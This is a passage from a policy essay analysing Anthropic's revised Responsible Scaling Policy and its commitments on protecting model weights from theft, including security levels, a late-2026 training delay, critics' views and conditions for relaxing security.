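Anthropic recently reduced what it promises about security. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of what it thinks all frontier developers should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second list unilaterally.

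The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the world might be less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the change, gives three further reasons: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. To illustrate the last difficulty, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

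The table compares the parts of the two lists in version 3.4 that are most relevant to theft. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, which include security controls and filters against dangerous requests.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended security for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
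| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection and response | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research unprecedented levels of security, and keep central records of AI development to look for threats | Roughly SL4 |

To guard against new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that everyone adopt SL4-like security, but it doesn't promise to reach that level alone. Its own plan also includes advice on detecting and responding to such weapons, which would make society more resilient. But the advice won't protect anyone until governments act on it, so it can't yet replace the missing security.

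The industry-wide recommendations might also fail against the most capable states. For AI that automates research, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong case that stealing the weights wouldn't help even a team backed by a leading state cause a catastrophe. It thinks this probably requires security of about SL4, but only SL5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by such states.

Anthropic still promises to publish regular reports on its risks and safeguards, and to set public goals for improving security. It also promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it at least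 matches their safeguards. Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with a careless competitor, when a company is most tempted to neglect security.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April, it clarified that it can pause even when the policy doesn't require it to. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest, narrowed the threshold for automated research. None of the revisions restored the old commitment. In October, Anthropic also removed a goal from its separate safety roadmap because the company had completed it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes that goal as finding ways around the model's safeguards, which is a different problem from theft.

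The recommendation of SL4-like security for AI that speeds up research no longer concerns only future models. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a revised investor prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold for this recommendation. One way to meet it is to observe or expect AI progress at twice its earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

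By Anthropic's own recommendations, a developer in its position should now have security of about SL4. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to reach that level before training another model, and the company hasn't publicly shown that it has reached it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in early November to publish a report on where the company stands against its policy.

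Anthropic then chose to slow down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause in AI development but argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models and is setting up computing systems designed to make its weights harder to steal.

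Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and replaced some outside software with its own. It is also moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring. These are the company's own claims, and we can't infer from the number of fixes which attackers it could now stop.

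Six weeks is short compared with the years SL5 may take. In the illustrative timeline, finishing the model six weeks later would move the early theft from month 1 to month 2.5, so abandoning security would add at most 3.5 months of exposure instead of five. If security already held until month 6, the delay would give defenders no extra time, because others would still catch up on the same date.

Reactions to the February change were mixed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people relied on, which would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He also thinks Anthropic should at least try to meet the standards it recommends for everyone. In a second article, he describes the new policy as a plan with no real commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic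 had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might if competitors didn't make similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to make commitments it won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic hasn't abandoned weight security, and its recent actions suggest it is working harder on it. But it has given up a rule that would have required adequate safeguards before it trained or deployed a dangerous model. Whether security is ready in time now depends more on Anthropic's judgement and on its competitors. The November delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices to improve security, but its policy doesn't oblige it to do so again.

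### When a developer could safely relax security

A model's weights can stop being worth protecting before the defences are finished. In the illustrative timeline, others publish an equally capable model at month 6, when the 30-month defence is still a year from completion. After that, guarding the original weights no longer keeps the capability from anyone, and the money would do more good speeding up the defence. Even before month 6, the later the developer drops its security, the less the savings have to speed up the defence to break even. If the developer dropped its security at month 3 and a thief took a month to steal the model, attackers would get the capability two months early, so the savings would have to speed up the defence by only two months.

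For harms that depend on a fixed capability, such as cyberattacks by criminals, either of these conditions could justify weaker security:

- **Deployed defences.** The defences are in use, not just planned, and they cover all the serious harms that the model makes possible. Defenders have also tested them against the model itself or one at least as capable.
- **An equivalent open-weight model.** Anyone can download a model that matches the protected one in its dangerous skills, and the attackers in question can afford to run it. Similar scores on general benchmarks are not enough.

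For example, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attack, so stealing Opus 4.5 would probably add little to what hackers can already do. But this result doesn't measure the risk from biological weapons, so Anthropic would need separate evidence on those before it relaxed the model's security.

A theft must also give rival states little advantage, because patches and DNA screening don't slow their AI research. This condition is easier to meet for an old model than for one that is helping to build its successor. It is the main reason good public defences wouldn't justify relaxing security for the newest models.

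An international agreement could reduce the security that developers need against states. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers protect their weights against the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime, and those inside the regime don't have to treat one another as threats. This would be safe only if each side could verify that the others were following the rules. Developers would still need protection from criminals and from states that had not joined.

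In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed a security requirement by deciding that ASL-3 security didn't have to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The biological danger it was considering came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought people were more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to steal the model. It also thought few employees would be capable of stealing it. But one stolen copy can reach many people if the thief publishes it, so the argument holds only if publication is unlikely or would do little harm. The argument is even weaker for a model whose theft by a single state would be dangerous.

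A confirmed theft wouldn't normally justify ending a model's protection, because other attackers might still not have the weights. If the thief published the weights, the developer could treat the model like any other open-weight model.

Even when these conditions are met, the developer should plan for the possibility that people will find new ways to misuse an old model. Weights that contain sensitive training data may need protection for longer. The developer also has to separate the systems that store old models from those that store new ones, because a thief who gets into a poorly protected system could use it to reach a better protected one.
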